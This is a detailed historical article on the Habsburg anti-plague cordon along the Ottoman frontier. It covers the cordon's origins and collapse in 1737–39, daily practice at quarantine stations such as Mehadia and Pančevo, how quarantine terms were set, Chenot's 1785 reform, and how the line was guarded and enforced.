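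Until July 1727, this was an ordinary emergency response. That month the commission advised that the quarantine could be cut to fourteen days but should not end. In November it rose to forty-two days. From then on the authorities lengthened or shortened the quarantine in response to the news, but they no longer lifted it entirely. Charles VI made this official with a patent of 22 October 1728.

An ordinance of 3 October 1731 set the working rules. A physician, or at least an experienced surgeon, had to examine everyone who arrived, and if one traveller fell ill during quarantine, the term began again for all of them. The staff who served the travellers could not leave the station or mix with other people. Bronza adds that each station was supposed to have a lieutenant, thirty horsemen and three border guards. Officials reprinted the ordinance in 1740, and in 1759 they were still reminding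 stations in the Banat to follow it exactly.

Serbia had never had quarantine before, according to *Preventive Measures Against the Spread of the Plague*. Its main station was Paraćin, on the road between Vienna and Istanbul, and the other principal station was Craiova in Lesser Wallachia. The rules at Paraćin were strict, so some merchants went through Negotin or Calafat instead, where the quarantine was shorter and the staff less careful. Paraćin was also too small to handle the 200 families of the Albanian Kelmendi clan who arrived at the end of 1732. Đorđević, in *The Habsburg border control policy against the spread of the plague*, describes instructions the commission issued in the 1730s to improve the cordon and bring the border provinces under one system.

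Despite these faults, Pešalj finds no major outbreak in the Habsburg lands between the founding of the cordon and 1737. Bronza includes 1729 to 1732 in a list of epidemics, but writes later in the same article that plague appeared only once after the cordon began, in the great epidemic of 1739–42. Any cases around 1730 were probably few.

### The collapse of 1737–1739

The Habsburgs went to war with the Ottomans again in 1737, and in October news reached Vienna of plague at Banja Luka in Bosnia. As it had before 1726, the commission drew a reserve line further back, this time along the rivers Tisza, Mureș and Danube to protect Hungary. The line left the Banat and Transylvania outside, and the epidemic spread in both.

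Meanwhile, the Habsburgs were losing the border where the stations in front of this line stood. In March 1738, as Ottoman forces advanced, they moved the Paraćin quarantine north to Jagodina, and soon abandoned it. That summer they improvised a station at Pančevo, on the north bank of the Danube. By November, travellers from Bosnia were entering through another station at Brod, on the Sava. In February 1739, the commission ordered the commander of Belgrade to build a plague hospital across the river near Zemun.

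Officials tried new internal cordons, patrol boats and double quarantine, but plague still entered Buda in March 1739. It reached the border of Lower Austria and stopped there only after the war ended in September. Cases continued in Transylvania until March 1740, and in Slavonia and Srem until August.

The war did so much damage because a quarantine station is no use against a retreating army. Soldiers cross wherever they can, and they can hardly stop for three weeks of quarantine with the enemy behind them. Civilians presumably fled with them. Within a few months, infected people were on both sides of any line the commission could draw, and the stations were in the wrong places.

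Pešalj concludes that the cordon depended on peace and a stable border, and the dates support this. They do not support the study's further claim that the network of stations built after the peace stopped the epidemic. Plague ended in Transylvania in the month the commission decided to build the network, and in Slavonia only a month after it chose the sites. A few wartime stations were already working and may have helped. But the end of the fighting and the usual decline of an epidemic as it runs out of people to infect seem a better explanation.

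One war is not much to generalise from, but a later one offers a useful comparison. From 1768 the Russians and Ottomans fought in Wallachia and Moldavia, beside the Habsburg border, while the monarchy stayed out. Balázs and Foley call this war a crucial test of the cordon. The Habsburgs had no plague defences on their north-eastern border when it began, but they set some up within months, with great success. So a neighbouring war did not have to break the cordon, even when there was plague. In 1737, by contrast, the Habsburgs' own army was fighting and the border was moving.

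### The second network

The peace of 1739 pushed the border back north but made it easier to guard, because much of it now followed the Sava and the Danube. Both governments also took the border more seriously. Ingrao and Pešalj point out that the treaty of 1699 had let people on both banks share the border rivers and their islands, whereas after 1739 even fishermen could not cross the middle of the river.

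The Sanitary Court Commission formally decided to rebuild on 17 March 1740. It brought back the rules of 1731 and asked the provincial authorities where the stations should go. In Transylvania, local officials objected that stations at the passes would encroach on their powers. On 12 July the commission settled on twelve sites: four on the Sava, two in the Banat and six in the Carpathians. These included Pančevo, Brod and Zemun, where stations had been improvised during the war, because the new border happened to run past all three.

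The stations were working by October 1742, when plague in Ottoman Serbia lengthened the quarantine to forty-two days. Those in the far west took longer, and Vienna did not always know which stations already existed there. In August 1742 the War Council ordered a general to find a site for a large new station near Novi, on the river Una. Officials in Osijek replied that nearby Kostajnica already had a station and a second was unnecessary. The next year the government decided to construct a new building at Kostajnica instead. The governor of Croatia insisted on durable materials and no ornament, though Bronza says it ended up looking like a lavish fort.

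Three more Carpathian stations, Vulcan, Timiș and Oituz, appear in the records in 1751. Slunj and Rudanovac in Croatia followed in 1753. These brought the total to eighteen, and the network covered the whole border from the Adriatic to Poland.

Ingrao and Pešalj note that by 1752 the government openly counted on the cordon to catch bandits, spies, smugglers and deserters, and to stop peasants from emigrating. These jobs gave the army and the treasury their own reasons to keep the line manned in years without plague. The later extension of the Military Border to the Banat and Transylvania put the whole line under army guard.

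The last step was to gather the rules into a general sanitary law, which the Deputation began work on in 1765 and Maria Theresa issued in January 1770. Most of it dealt with the cordon, and it cut quarantine terms, which had grown extraordinarily long in the 1760s, back to a maximum of forty-two days. After a further code on animal diseases, the Deputation's president, Baron Koller, thought the rules were complete and further meetings unnecessary. Maria Theresa abolished the Deputation in 1776, and the cordon, which had once required a new decision for every epidemic, could now run without the body that had created it.

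### When did the cordon begin?

Historians give different starting dates, mostly because they are dating different things.

| Date | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1710 | Joseph I's plague rules and temporary cordon | The first official rules for the border |
| 1726–1727 | The commission imposes quarantine and does not lift it | Permanence in practice |
| 1728 | Charles VI's patent | Permanence in law |
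| 1753 | Slunj and Rudanovac open | Stations along the whole border |
| 1770 | The general sanitary law | A single code |

The border militia's duty to supply guards for a cordon goes back to 1710, so there is some basis for dating the frontier cordon to that year. But Joseph I's cordon was the temporary one inside the monarchy. The Marathon Initiative's *Emperor Joseph's Solution to Coronavirus* (2020) mistakenly credits him with a continuous cordon along the Ottoman frontier that outlived him by a century and a half.

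Most specialists say the measure became permanent in 1728. The Austrian historian Erna Lesky dated the formal decision to Charles VI's patent of that year, and Scheutz, Bronza, and Ingrao and Pešalj all use the same year. In his later study, Pešalj places the change in the epidemic of 1726–27, when the quarantine became continuous. The earlier date seems to better describe what travellers met at the border, since the patent confirmed a practice already a year or two old.

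Historians who give later dates are looking for a finished system. Gunther Rothenberg and Tanasije Ilić start the cordon with the law of 1770, although the title of Rothenberg's article dates it from 1710 to 1871. Bronza accepts 1728 as the real beginning but argues that wars took up so much money and attention that a dense network of quarantines began only after 1763. That is hard to reconcile with the eighteen stations that Pešalj finds in the commission's records ten years earlier, unless "dense" refers to the size and staffing of the stations.

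How successful the cordon looks depends on the start date chosen. If it began in 1710, the Vienna epidemic of 1713 counts as a failure. If it began in 1728, Vienna no longer counts, but the Buda epidemic of 1739 still does. A start date of 1770 excludes both, and the record looks much better because it omits the sixty years in which the Habsburgs were learning to run the cordon.

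## What happened to people and goods at a quarantine station?

All eighteen stations followed the ordinance of 1731, but monthly tables of who passed through in the eighteenth century probably survive for only two, Pančevo and Mehadia, both in the Banat. Mehadia lay in the hills on the Habsburg side of the border, a short way from the Ottoman fortress of Orșova. Sutterlüti (2016), in *Die Kontumaz in Mehadia*, counted 1,433 arrivals there in forty-three months between 1752 and 1756, or about 400 a year. This was moderate traffic compared with Transylvania in the 1760s, where two stations each took in more than 1,000 people a year and another took in fewer than seventy.

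### From the gate to the certificate

A traveller entered Mehadia through a gate beside the inspection house. The director received him there, and the surgeon looked for signs of plague without touching him. Anyone who already seemed ill had to turn back. The director questioned the rest. Under the sanitary code of 1770, he asked their names, whether they were Ottoman subjects with proper travel papers, and whether they carried goods or letters. He also asked where they had set out from, which roads they had taken, where they were going and how healthy people were along the way. According to Pešalj, anyone who had been in contact with plague victims also had to turn back.

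A traveller from an infected town therefore had good reason to lie. Under a patent of August 1766, anyone who gave a false place of origin to escape a long quarantine faced the death penalty, at least on paper.

The surgeon was usually a craftsman who had learned to recognise contagious diseases by experience, because the monarchy had too few university-trained physicians. In 1768 Joseph II, Maria Theresa's son and co-ruler, thought Mehadia and its outer station at Jupalnic the best and most orderly on the border. But Sutterlüti reports that the staff there, especially the surgeon, lacked the training to tell plague patients from healthy people. A missed diagnosis at the gate did limited harm, because someone with plague would get visibly worse within days, while still confined inside the station.

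At Mehadia the wall was about three metres high. Each lodging had a living room, a kitchen and its own walled yard, so neighbours could not meet. People who had arrived on the same day sometimes shared a lodging, and one of the station's cleaning servants lived with them. Every day the occupants went out into the yard, and the surgeon examined them from a safe distance.

Each station had an "exposed" part for travellers and uncleaned goods, and an "unexposed" part for goods that had been through quarantine. Officials divided the staff in the same way. At Pančevo the surgeon, the overseer of goods and the cleaning servants lived inside the palisade, while the director and the interpreter lived in the town and avoided direct contact.

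The separation was far from perfect. Pančevo's station stood in the middle of the town, with private houses on three sides. Travellers in quarantine had to go out for fresh water, so guards walked them to the river Tamiš, where the townspeople also drew theirs. Pešalj writes that the authorities talked for years about moving the station outside the town but never did.

If a traveller fell ill, staff moved him to a hospital and everyone else's term began again, as the 1731 ordinance required. A merchant on the twentieth day of twenty-one could be held for another three weeks because of a stranger's fever. The rule was still sensible, because the term had to count from the last time a person could have caught the infection, and that might be the same morning if someone nearby had just fallen ill. But it also gave travellers a motive to hide a companion's illness. Having a servant live with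 them presumably made this harder.

At the end of the term, the director examined the travellers and their belongings once more, and he and the surgeon signed a certificate of good health. By then the travellers had paid for several weeks of food. Sutterlüti cites Jesner, who studied Transylvania and found the provisions miserable for the price. From 1767 Transylvanian subjects at least received bread every day.

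### Goods, and the men who slept on them

Much of a station's work involved baggage. On 25 February 1752 the arrivals at Pančevo included a Greek merchant named Nicola George with a servant and four horses, a woman named Wojka who was coming to settle, and two unmarried brothers. The day's entry also lists 178 bales: seventy-four of leather, forty of yellow wax and sixty-four of mixed wares. A month later the station held thirty-five people and 330 bales. Horses needed no quarantine of their own and left with their owners.

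Officials sorted goods by how easily they thought miasma would cling to them. The riskiest were *giftfangend*, "poison-catching". Under the 1731 ordinance, as Sutterlüti describes it, the main treatments were these:

| What arrived | What the staff did |
|---|---|
| Oranges and lemons | Washed the sacks or crates and let the fruit through, in theory at once |
| Coffee and rice | Tipped them out of their containers and aired them for three weeks, out of the rain |
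| Wool, cotton, flax, hair and yarn | Aired them for six weeks and loosened them several times |
| Furs and leather | Aired them outdoors for six weeks |
| Travellers' clothes | Aired them and smoked them with sulphur |
| Coins | Washed them in salt water or soapy water |
| Letters | Opened them and cleaned them with vinegar |
| Anything they could not clean | Burned it |

The ordinance didn't cover many of the goods that merchants later brought, so directors had to decide how to clean them and how much to charge. These cleaning fees were a station's main income, and Ottoman merchants suspected that they were a hidden tax, which the treaties forbade. Leopold Philipp Lagler, a customs inspector who reviewed the fees in 1742, admitted that some were high simply because the goods were valuable and the merchants would pay. He drew up a new tariff and went through it with three Ottoman Greek merchants,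 who signed a note calling it reasonable. In 1750 merchants complained that the Mehadia station was charging them to wash wool they had already washed. Pešalj reports that the commission in Vienna stopped this.

The town of Pančevo had an inn where Ottoman merchants who had finished their own quarantine could wait for their bales or business partners.

Before releasing dangerous goods, the staff tested them on people. Cleaning servants took turns pushing their arms into bales of linen, cotton and wool, or sleeping for several nights on packs of leather and fur. Officials reasoned that any miasma in the goods would stick to the servants and make them ill. In February 1768, three servants at Zemun fell ill with bubonic plague after sleeping on sheep fleeces.

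The test was cruel, but it probably worked quite well, for a reason nobody at the time understood. Hungry fleas move towards warm bodies, so having a man sleep on a fleece is a good way to find out whether it contains fleas. The three cases are also the best evidence from any station in these records that plague could arrive in merchandise. They don't quite prove it, because infected rats in the warehouse could have passed fleas to all three men. But if the fleeces were the source, a surgeon who examined only people would have missed the infection.

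### How the authorities set the length

For most of the eighteenth century, the length of quarantine depended on where plague was reported. Quarantine lasted twenty-one days (the "healthy" term) when there were no reports of plague in the Ottoman Empire's European provinces. It lasted twenty-eight days (the "suspicious" term) when there was plague in a distant province or a serious rumour of it, and forty-two days (the "pestilent" term) when there was an epidemic in a province next to the border.

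Setting different quarantine terms for different travellers was harder on land than at sea. A port could hold one ship for twenty-one days and another for forty-two because the people on the two ships had not mixed, but travellers on land shared roads and inns. Elsewhere in Europe, authorities treated everyone behind a cordon like passengers on one ship and held them all for the same term, usually the longest. The Habsburg authorities set the term separately for each stretch of border, which let them keep quarantine short wherever the nearest province was healthy.

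Pančevo and Zemun both faced Belgrade and were no more than thirty kilometres apart, but they belonged to different provinces and often had different quarantine terms. In the summer of 1759 Pančevo and Mehadia were closed while Zemun stayed open. The Ottoman governor of Vidin protested because the traffic and its customs duties were going to his colleague in Belgrade. Restrictions could also target a single province. In June 1756 the Banat administration told Pančevo to refuse everyone from Wallachia and to hold travellers from elsewhere for about forty days.

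The Sanitary Court Deputation made the final decision on any change, but its orders took time to arrive, and directors could lengthen the quarantine on their own authority while they waited. Sutterlüti compared the terms Vienna ordered with those people actually served at Mehadia, and found that its director, Mathias Perner, also shortened them. At the start of April 1753 he cut the term from forty-two days to twenty-one before the official decision was sent. In late March 1756 he cut it from fifty-six days to about twenty, some weeks before Vienna sent the order.

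Sometimes the orders themselves caused the confusion. Johann Paitsch, the director at Pančevo, received one order dated 7 January 1755 to raise the quarantine term to forty-two days and another, dated the next day, to keep it at twenty-one. Also on 8 January, Mehadia began holding people for about forty-two days, although neither a scout nor travellers from Wallachia could confirm any plague there.

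Despite an eight-month gap, Mehadia's tables show that the length of quarantine changed at least sixteen times between May 1752 and August 1756. A merchant on his way to the border could usually count on getting in, but he could not know whether quarantine would take three weeks or eight.

### News from the Ottoman side

Treatment at a station depended on where plague was, so the authorities worked hard to track it. Habsburg diplomats in Istanbul sent reports, and their couriers asked about illness along the road to Zemun. With the princes' approval, Transylvania's sanitary commission kept agents in Bucharest and Iași, the capitals of Wallachia and Moldavia. One agent, a surgeon named Stubler, received a salary of 500 gulden and a supplement of 300 in 1750. Border commanders paid informants to cross the frontier and look around; the general in Slavonia had a fund to pay them two gulden a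 day.

Officials wanted to know which villages were affected, what the symptoms were, and how many people were sick or had died. In April 1756 a Greek traveller named Duca Theodor Dimbar told Paitsch about a new disease in Drama, a town in Macedonia. It began with a high fever and a very sore throat. Some people died within a day, but those who survived three days of fever recovered. Paitsch could use a description like this to judge how closely the disease resembled plague.

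The best-documented scouting journey is Dimo Sifkovith's. In November 1755 Paitsch heard rumours of plague around the Ottoman cities of Niš and Sofia. He chose Sifkovith, from the village of Omoljica near Pančevo, to investigate. The route ran south-east through Niš, Sofia, Pazardzhik and Plovdiv, then down to Serres and Thessaloniki on the Aegean side, and home through Bitola. Paitsch gave him sixty gulden for expenses.

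Sifkovith travelled as a merchant to hide his purpose from the Ottoman authorities, so he needed money to trade with. Paitsch supplied 100 piasters, the Ottoman currency, and a group of Greek merchants in Grocka added another 200. Sifkovith sent back reports as he went. He returned at the beginning of January 1756 and said that there was no sign of an epidemic in the central Balkans. Meanwhile Paitsch had sent a second man, George Bullia of Grocka, to check the story about Niš. Bullia left on 24 December, returned on 3 January and also reported no epidemic.

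Pešalj presents the Grocka merchants as willing partners in the system who wanted to show that the rumours were false and longer quarantine unnecessary. Their interest also weakened the arrangement, because two-thirds of the scout's trading capital came from people who stood to lose money if he found plague. Nothing suggests that Sifkovith lied, and Bullia's report is some check on him, although Bullia also came from Grocka. But a careful official would have wanted at least one informant with no ties to the trade.

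The trip also took well over a month, so Sifkovith's earliest observations were long out of date by the time he got home. His good news made no difference at Mehadia. Plague had turned up at a Transylvanian station in November, and Mehadia's quarantine term stayed at fifty-six days until late March.

#### Who gained from false news

People could gain from hiding plague or from inventing it. Travellers kept quiet about illness on the road to avoid a longer quarantine. In 1759 the Ottoman bey, or local governor, of Kladovo on the Danube tried to suppress news of plague in Pazardzhik because he wanted the nearby crossing to stay open and keep bringing in customs money.

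Merchants sometimes tried to prolong quarantine, because it made Ottoman goods scarcer in the monarchy, raised prices for anyone who already had stock there, and could leave a competitor stuck at the border. In October 1769 officials discovered that reports of plague in Plovdiv and Pazardzhik, on the main road to Istanbul, were false. In early 1753 Banat officials suspected that the princes of Wallachia and Moldavia were spreading plague stories to stop their subjects from emigrating and to secure their tax revenue. Pešalj isn't convinced that this would have worked, since the Habsburgs welcomed immigrants and turned away only the sick.

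Sutterlüti found more false reports of disease than confirmed ones in Mehadia's records. Perner blamed a false report of plague at Vidin and on the island of Orșova on crafty "Turkish malice".

False alarms delayed merchants by weeks. Missing a real outbreak could have done far more harm, and Mehadia missed one in 1756. On 3 July a scout confirmed that plague had been raging in Wallachia, especially in Bucharest, for more than two months. From the end of March until 21 June, Mehadia had held arrivals for only about twenty days each, the term for healthy times, so it was using the short quarantine for much of the spring while plague was spreading in Wallachia.

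The mistake was less dangerous than it sounds, because even the healthy term was long enough for anyone infected before arrival to fall ill inside the station. The strongest argument for a permanent quarantine in either station's records is that it gave the authorities some protection against plague they had not yet heard about.

### Fifty-six days in the Banat

In pestilent times officials could shut a crossing, but a full closure hurt both sides of the border. To avoid one, they could use *pre-quarantine*, in which travellers first spent a trial period at an outer station and, if they stayed healthy, moved on to the main station for the ordinary term. Mehadia's outer station was Jupalnic (Schuppanek in German). In July 1756, with plague in Wallachia, the authorities closed all the other stations between Transylvania and the Adriatic for several months. Pešalj writes that the Jupalnic–Mehadia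 crossing kept accepting people, though Sutterlüti mentions a temporary closure there too, ordered on 22 July.

Zemun, the busiest crossing, got a similar arrangement in 1762, after years of talks with the Ottoman government. It became the outer station for a new main station at Banovci. Zemun's director, Datus, was afraid of losing influence and delayed the plan for a while. The Deputation punished him by sending him to Slunj, which had hardly any traffic.

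The trouble with pre-quarantine was that it added to a term that was already long. The summer of 1754 shows how far this could go. In May reports reached Mehadia of plague in Bulgaria and Wallachia, and later at Serres in Macedonia. These are the terms Sutterlüti found for the following months:

| Period | Days ordered | Days served at Mehadia |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January to 27 May 1754 | 28 | 28 |
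| 28 May to 26 July 1754 | Probably 28 | 41 |
| 11 July to 26 August 1754 | 56 | 55, including 14 at the outer station |
| 5 September to 18 November 1754 | Probably 56 | 41 |
| 27 November 1754 to 3 January 1755 | 21 | 20 |

Two of the periods overlap in the records. The missing day in several rows may depend only on whether the day of arrival is counted.

A merchant who reached Jupalnic on 1 August, for example, stayed there for fourteen days, until 14 August, and then spent forty-two days at Mehadia, until 25 September. But according to Pešalj, the plague was still far from the border, in Istanbul and southern Macedonia, and the prescribed term in such a case was twenty-eight days. The authorities had doubled his stay, which should have ended on 28 August.

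The extra detention had almost no medical benefit. If an infected flea had bitten the traveller the night before he arrived, he would normally have been ill by about 8 August, while he was still at the outer station. The fourteen days of pre-quarantine would have been enough to reveal the infection with almost a week to spare. The normal twenty-eight days would have left a margin of about twenty days, and the fifty-six he served left about forty-eight.

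Fleas in a merchant's baggage might survive even twenty-eight days in a cool, damp, tightly packed bale. They were much less likely to survive forty-two days, and less likely still to survive fifty-six. So a term far longer than necessary for the merchant could be reasonable for his wool, if nobody opened the bale.

But the staff did open it, and they aired and loosened it for weeks. A flea in the merchant's own shirt would bite him within days, and he would fall ill early in his stay. Washing people's clothes and unpacking their bags early on would have done more good than keeping them in the room for another month.

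The Deputation knew that such quarantines were long but preferred them to closing the border. Ottoman officials accepted quarantine in principle and thought it reasonable to turn away the visibly ill, but they objected to border closures and to quarantines longer than the standard forty-two days.

The authorities also made exceptions to the minimum term. In April 1758 they cut it to fourteen days in the Karlovac district in the far west, which had little long-distance trade and depended on food from Bosnia. In 1754 and 1760 they let border soldiers who went to Bosnia to buy food return without quarantine. Later, much of this local trade moved to markets where buyers and sellers never touched.

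### Up to 168 days for a bale of cotton

Quarantines kept getting longer in the 1760s. When plague reached the border, travellers could face eighty-four days. In November 1766 the Deputation ordered up to eighty-four days for cotton and wool too. In pestilent times, where there was an outer station, it required eighty-four days there and another eighty-four at the main one. Under this rule a bale of cotton that arrived on 1 October would have come out in the middle of March. Fleas were unlikely to live nearly that long, even in a bale that nobody had aired.

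Officials may have kept quarantines long because people would blame them if they shortened one and plague got in, whereas the cost of an extra month fell mostly on merchants. The two-stage stations also made it easy to add one full term to another.

In October 1769, while discussing measures against Poland, the Deputation reconsidered its order and admitted that it was absurd. No other state required more than forty-two days. The monarchy's physicians agreed that plague would appear within twenty-one days of contact with miasma, and Gerard van Swieten, the chief medical authority in Vienna, approved this view. They therefore considered a longer quarantine unnecessary, and one of more than forty-two days unreasonable. Their theory was wrong, and their limit was nearly three times too high by modern standards, but it was a great improvement on 168 days. The code of 1770 restored the forty-two-day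 maximum, and the two-stage system ended that year.

The three servants at Zemun had fallen ill only twenty months before that discussion. Their case justified caution with wool but not eighty-four days of quarantine, because sleeping on the fleeces for a few nights had been enough to reveal the danger.

### Adam Chenot and the reform of 1785

Adam Chenot, a physician from Luxembourg who worked in Transylvania, thought that even the new limits were too long. He had complained as early as 1764 that the long quarantine terms had no medical justification and needlessly burdened trade. Wellcome Collection's *Adam Chenot* lists a Latin treatise on plague that he published in 1766 and a German translation from 1776. He also had direct experience of the Transylvanian plague of 1770–71, which he wrote about in *Historia pestis Transilvanicae*, published only in 1799, ten years after his death.

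Chenot had watched plague cases develop in the border stations, and he concluded that people caught the disease only through direct contact with a sick person or by using clothes that a victim had recently worn. He was wrong about direct contact, because ordinary bubonic plague usually needs a flea to spread. But people who avoid the sick and their clothes also avoid many of the fleas, so his advice was still useful.

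In 1773 Joseph II visited the stations in Transylvania and decided that the forty-two-day quarantine was hurting Habsburg trade and production. He encouraged Chenot to write a proposal. Chenot suggested that in healthy times people should bathe, have their clothes washed and travel on, and that goods should pass without waiting. In suspicious times the quarantine would last ten days, and in pestilent times twenty at most.

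The medical faculty of Vienna University, which advised the government, rejected Chenot's proposal six times between 1775 and 1784. It did not change its mind even after Joseph, by then sole ruler, brought Chenot to Vienna to defend the proposal in person. Prince Kaunitz, who ran Habsburg foreign policy, objected on different grounds, warning that other states, particularly the Italian ones, would think the new terms too permissive. This was a serious risk because Habsburg travellers relied on foreign health boards to accept their certificates.

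Joseph insisted, and in March 1785 the two sides compromised. Chenot got his terms for people, while goods kept the old ones:

| Regime | People before 1785 | People from 1785 | Goods from 1785 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 21 days | None | 21 days |
| Suspicious | 28 days | 10 days | 28 days |
| Pestilent | 42 days | 20 days | 42 days |

To avoid alarming other states, the government never put the reform into law, and it applied the new terms on the land border but not at its ports. As an exception, people from places such as Istanbul, where plague hardly ever went away, had to wait seven days even in healthy times. Sutterlüti adds that the staff now preferred washing goods to airing them. The new terms probably explain why *The Plage, Kontumazen and Quarantine* (Buczynski 2021) gives a range of ten to forty-two days for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries together.

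Modern knowledge of plague supports most of the compromise. Twenty days of quarantine is ample for a person, and ten is usually enough, with only about two days to spare. Keeping goods longer than people was also sensible, although twenty-one days may have been too short for a bale that nobody had opened properly.

The healthy regime was the weak point. Before 1785, a traveller from a province with an undiscovered epidemic still spent three weeks under a surgeon's observation. Afterwards he could cross without stopping unless he came from a place on the exception list, so the authorities had to hear about an epidemic before its first carriers reached the border. In 1756, the news from Bucharest had taken more than two months to arrive.

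## How was the line between the stations guarded, and who paid for it?

Quarantine was useless if people could walk around it. The eighteen stations were about 100 km apart on average, and the few hundred people who staffed them watched only the official crossings. Thousands of men guarded the land in between, day and night, all year round. Most were border soldiers, the peasants of the Military Border who held land in return for service.

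### Towers, patrols and boats

The Habsburgs built the first watch houses on the Slavonian border soon after 1699, to give warning of Ottoman attacks. By the 1720s nobody expected raids in peacetime, so the guards watched for travellers instead. According to Kambič (2024), in *Habsburški mejni kordon proti Osmanskemu cesarstvu kot branik zdravja*, there were more than two thousand towers by the mid-1760s, or about one every 900 metres. An order of 1765 set them about fifteen minutes' walk apart in flat country. In the wooded hills of Croatia they could be much closer together, because the guards in each tower had to see the towers on either side and the ground between them.

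A typical tower had one main room and a roofed terrace with a chest-high fence. The guards climbed a ladder, which they pulled up in times of danger, and they could shoot through holes in the floor. Along the Sava the towers stood on wooden posts a couple of metres high, which kept the men dry during the spring floods and let them see further. A road connected the towers, and patrols went out from them to look for signs that someone had crossed. When plague was near, commanders put extra posts between the regular ones.

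At night the guards fired shots to alert their neighbours. By the nineteenth century, guards at the main posts could also use mallets to strike a plate hung between two poles or, after dark, light a bundle of tarred straw on a high pole. An alarm could travel from Dalmatia to Serbia in sixty to ninety minutes, though many alarms were false. The guards also sent regular reports to their officers, but usually had nothing to report.

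Two special forces covered the difficult terrain. The *Seressaner* were mobile patrols who hunted robbers, smugglers and deserters, mainly in the Croatian hills. They numbered 920 in 1823, according to Pešalj. Their local dress was much like that on the Ottoman side, so they could sometimes cross over to spy and find out whether people there were ill. A battalion of boatmen called *Tschaikisten*, founded in 1763–64, patrolled the Sava and the Danube from spring to autumn in small galleys with oars, sails and two to four cannon.

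### How many guards it took

The best figures come from an 1823 estimate in Hietzinger's statistical survey of the Military Border. They are minimum numbers for each of the three alert levels. The Karlovac and Banal sections were both in Croatia. The last row shows the totals divided by 1,800 km.

| Section of the border | Healthy | Suspicious | Pestilent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlovac | 766 | 1,262 | 1,898 |
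| Banal | 338 | 1,009 | 1,266 |
| Slavonia | 1,317 | 2,003 | 2,360 |
| Banat | 634 | 746 | 1,150 |
| Transylvania | 1,124 | 1,778 | 3,392 |
| **Total** | **4,179** | **6,798** | **10,066** |
| Guards per kilometre | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

In healthy times there was one guard for every 430 metres. If there were still about two thousand towers in 1823, each had two men, who had to sleep during their week on duty, so for much of the time one man was watching about 900 metres of border. He might manage that on an open riverbank in daylight, but hardly in a forest at night. When plague was at the border, there were about five men to a tower, or one for every 180 metres.

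Rivers were easier to guard than hills. In Slavonia and the Banat, where most of the border was water, the pestilent regime required about 80 per cent more men than the healthy one. In Transylvania the number tripled, and on the Banal section it almost quadrupled. Commanders in the Carpathians could manage with fewer guards in winter, when snow blocked some of the passes.

The cordon occupied many more men than the table shows, because the guards changed every week. While one group stood watch, the previous group was going home and the next was getting ready or already on the way. Pešalj therefore triples the figures, which gives about 12,500 men in healthy times and 30,200 with plague at the border. The Military Border had 65,000 to 70,000 soldiers in the late 1760s and the 1770s, so if its strength was similar in 1823, the cordon occupied more than two-fifths of its soldiers during a serious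 epidemic. Some men in the Karlovac district also lived four days' walk from their posts, so a week on guard took them fifteen days.

### Transylvania's paid peasants

Before the 1760s, Transylvania had no border soldiers. Regular troops guarded the main roads and the stations, and the customs office paid armed peasants called *plăieși* to watch the byroads and mountain paths in between. Dr Grosse, the province's chief plague physician, inspected the *plăieși* in 1752 and found them badly trained and undisciplined. The army, the province and the treasury shared responsibility for the guards, but nobody had settled who was in charge of what. Grosse thought the system worked only against travellers who did not know the area. In practice, Transylvania was almost open to people who lived on either side of the border.

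In 1760 the Sanitary Court Deputation in Vienna tried to improve the service, but little of what it asked for happened. It ordered accurate lists of the guards, shooting practice and surprise inspections. It also wanted the guards to change posts every two weeks and never serve in their home district, so that they would not get too friendly with the locals.

Further west, border soldiers guarded the line, and in the Banat a provincial militia did much the same job. Between 1737 and the early 1750s, the army reorganised the western border troops into regiments with harsh discipline and yearly drills. Pešalj credits these changes with better guarding and less banditry. Local ties alone cannot explain why the *plăieși* did badly, because border soldiers were also local men who knew the paths and the people. But border soldiers had one chain of command, and their families farmed land in return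 for their service, so they presumably had more to lose.

Between 1762 and 1766 the government dissolved the *plăieși* and extended the Military Border to Transylvania and the Banat. It wanted to close the gaps in the cordon and to recruit more border troops, who were cheap and had made up about a quarter of the Habsburg army in the recent Seven Years' War. Pešalj argues that controlling the border mattered at least as much as recruitment, partly because the river battalion dates from the same years. That is weak evidence, since the battalion's galleys carried cannon and were useful in a war too. Grosse's report and the failed reforms of 1760 support the argument better.

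### Death on paper

Maria Theresa's penal patent of 25 August 1766 applied whenever quarantine was in force, even if there was no plague. According to Kambič, anyone who forged health papers or knowingly used forged ones would hang. The same penalty applied to an official who let someone through on a forged pass or released people from quarantine early, and to anyone who knew of this and did not report it within twenty-four hours. None of them could be pardoned. A traveller who mixed with other people before finishing quarantine also faced hanging. An innkeeper who took in guests without proper papers risked two years of forced labour and the loss of his trade.

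Officials were supposed to mark only the roads that led to stations and to hide the others. If someone tried to enter by another route during a plague alert, the guards had to warn him to turn back. If he refused, they had to shoot him, burn the body, and clean and confiscate his goods and animals. Burning the body quickly made sense, because fleas leave a corpse as it cools. If he had already got through, the authorities had to shoot him after a brief hearing, along with anyone who had knowingly helped him. The government published the patent in all the usual local languages, and nobody could plead ignorance.

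Later laws were milder. From 1769, ordinary criminal courts rather than military ones dealt with offences in healthy times. A law of 1805 mostly replaced the death penalty with prison, normally five to ten years for crossing illegally and up to twenty in the worst cases. The death penalty remained for violent or serious offences after the authorities declared an emergency. Guards still had orders to shoot anyone who crossed illegally and would not stop.

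Courts could be much more lenient than the patent. In 1773, seven years after it came out, the sailor Jovan Radojevics got a month of forced labour for visiting his brother on an Ottoman island. Pešalj explains that local authorities needed the border population's help and were careful not to alienate it. Kambič thinks severe criminal law probably contributed to the cordon's success, but his evidence is the text of the laws rather than a count of the sentences courts imposed. The risk of being shot at the riverbank may have deterred people more than the death penalty did.

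### Neighbours at Zemun

Locals were the line's weakest point, because they knew the ground and the guards' habits and had friends on the other side.

In the summer of 1762 Vuck Jankovics of Zemun left his wife Milicza and their children and ran off to Ottoman territory with his lover, Stoja Jovanova. They met near the town gates and crept down to the river, where an Ottoman boat was waiting as arranged. Milicza repeatedly asked a friend, Marin Vojkovics, to go to Belgrade and beg her husband to come home. He went several times, through fields and swamps. Ottoman subjects who brought firewood to Zemun took him over the river and back.

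The authorities noticed none of this until December 1763, when Vuck came home, saying that the spells Stoja had cast on him were broken. He had been away for a year and a half, so his return could not stay secret. They arrested him. Marin got fifty lashes, and Pešalj guesses from similar cases that Vuck got between a few months and a couple of years of hard labour.

Marin's trips were the main medical worry, because he kept going back and forth between a large Ottoman city and a Habsburg town without any quarantine, whereas Vuck had stayed away until the end. There was plague in Ottoman Serbia in 1762, and in December the Deputation closed the border to travellers from Belgrade. Pešalj does not date the trips, but some may well have fallen in this period.

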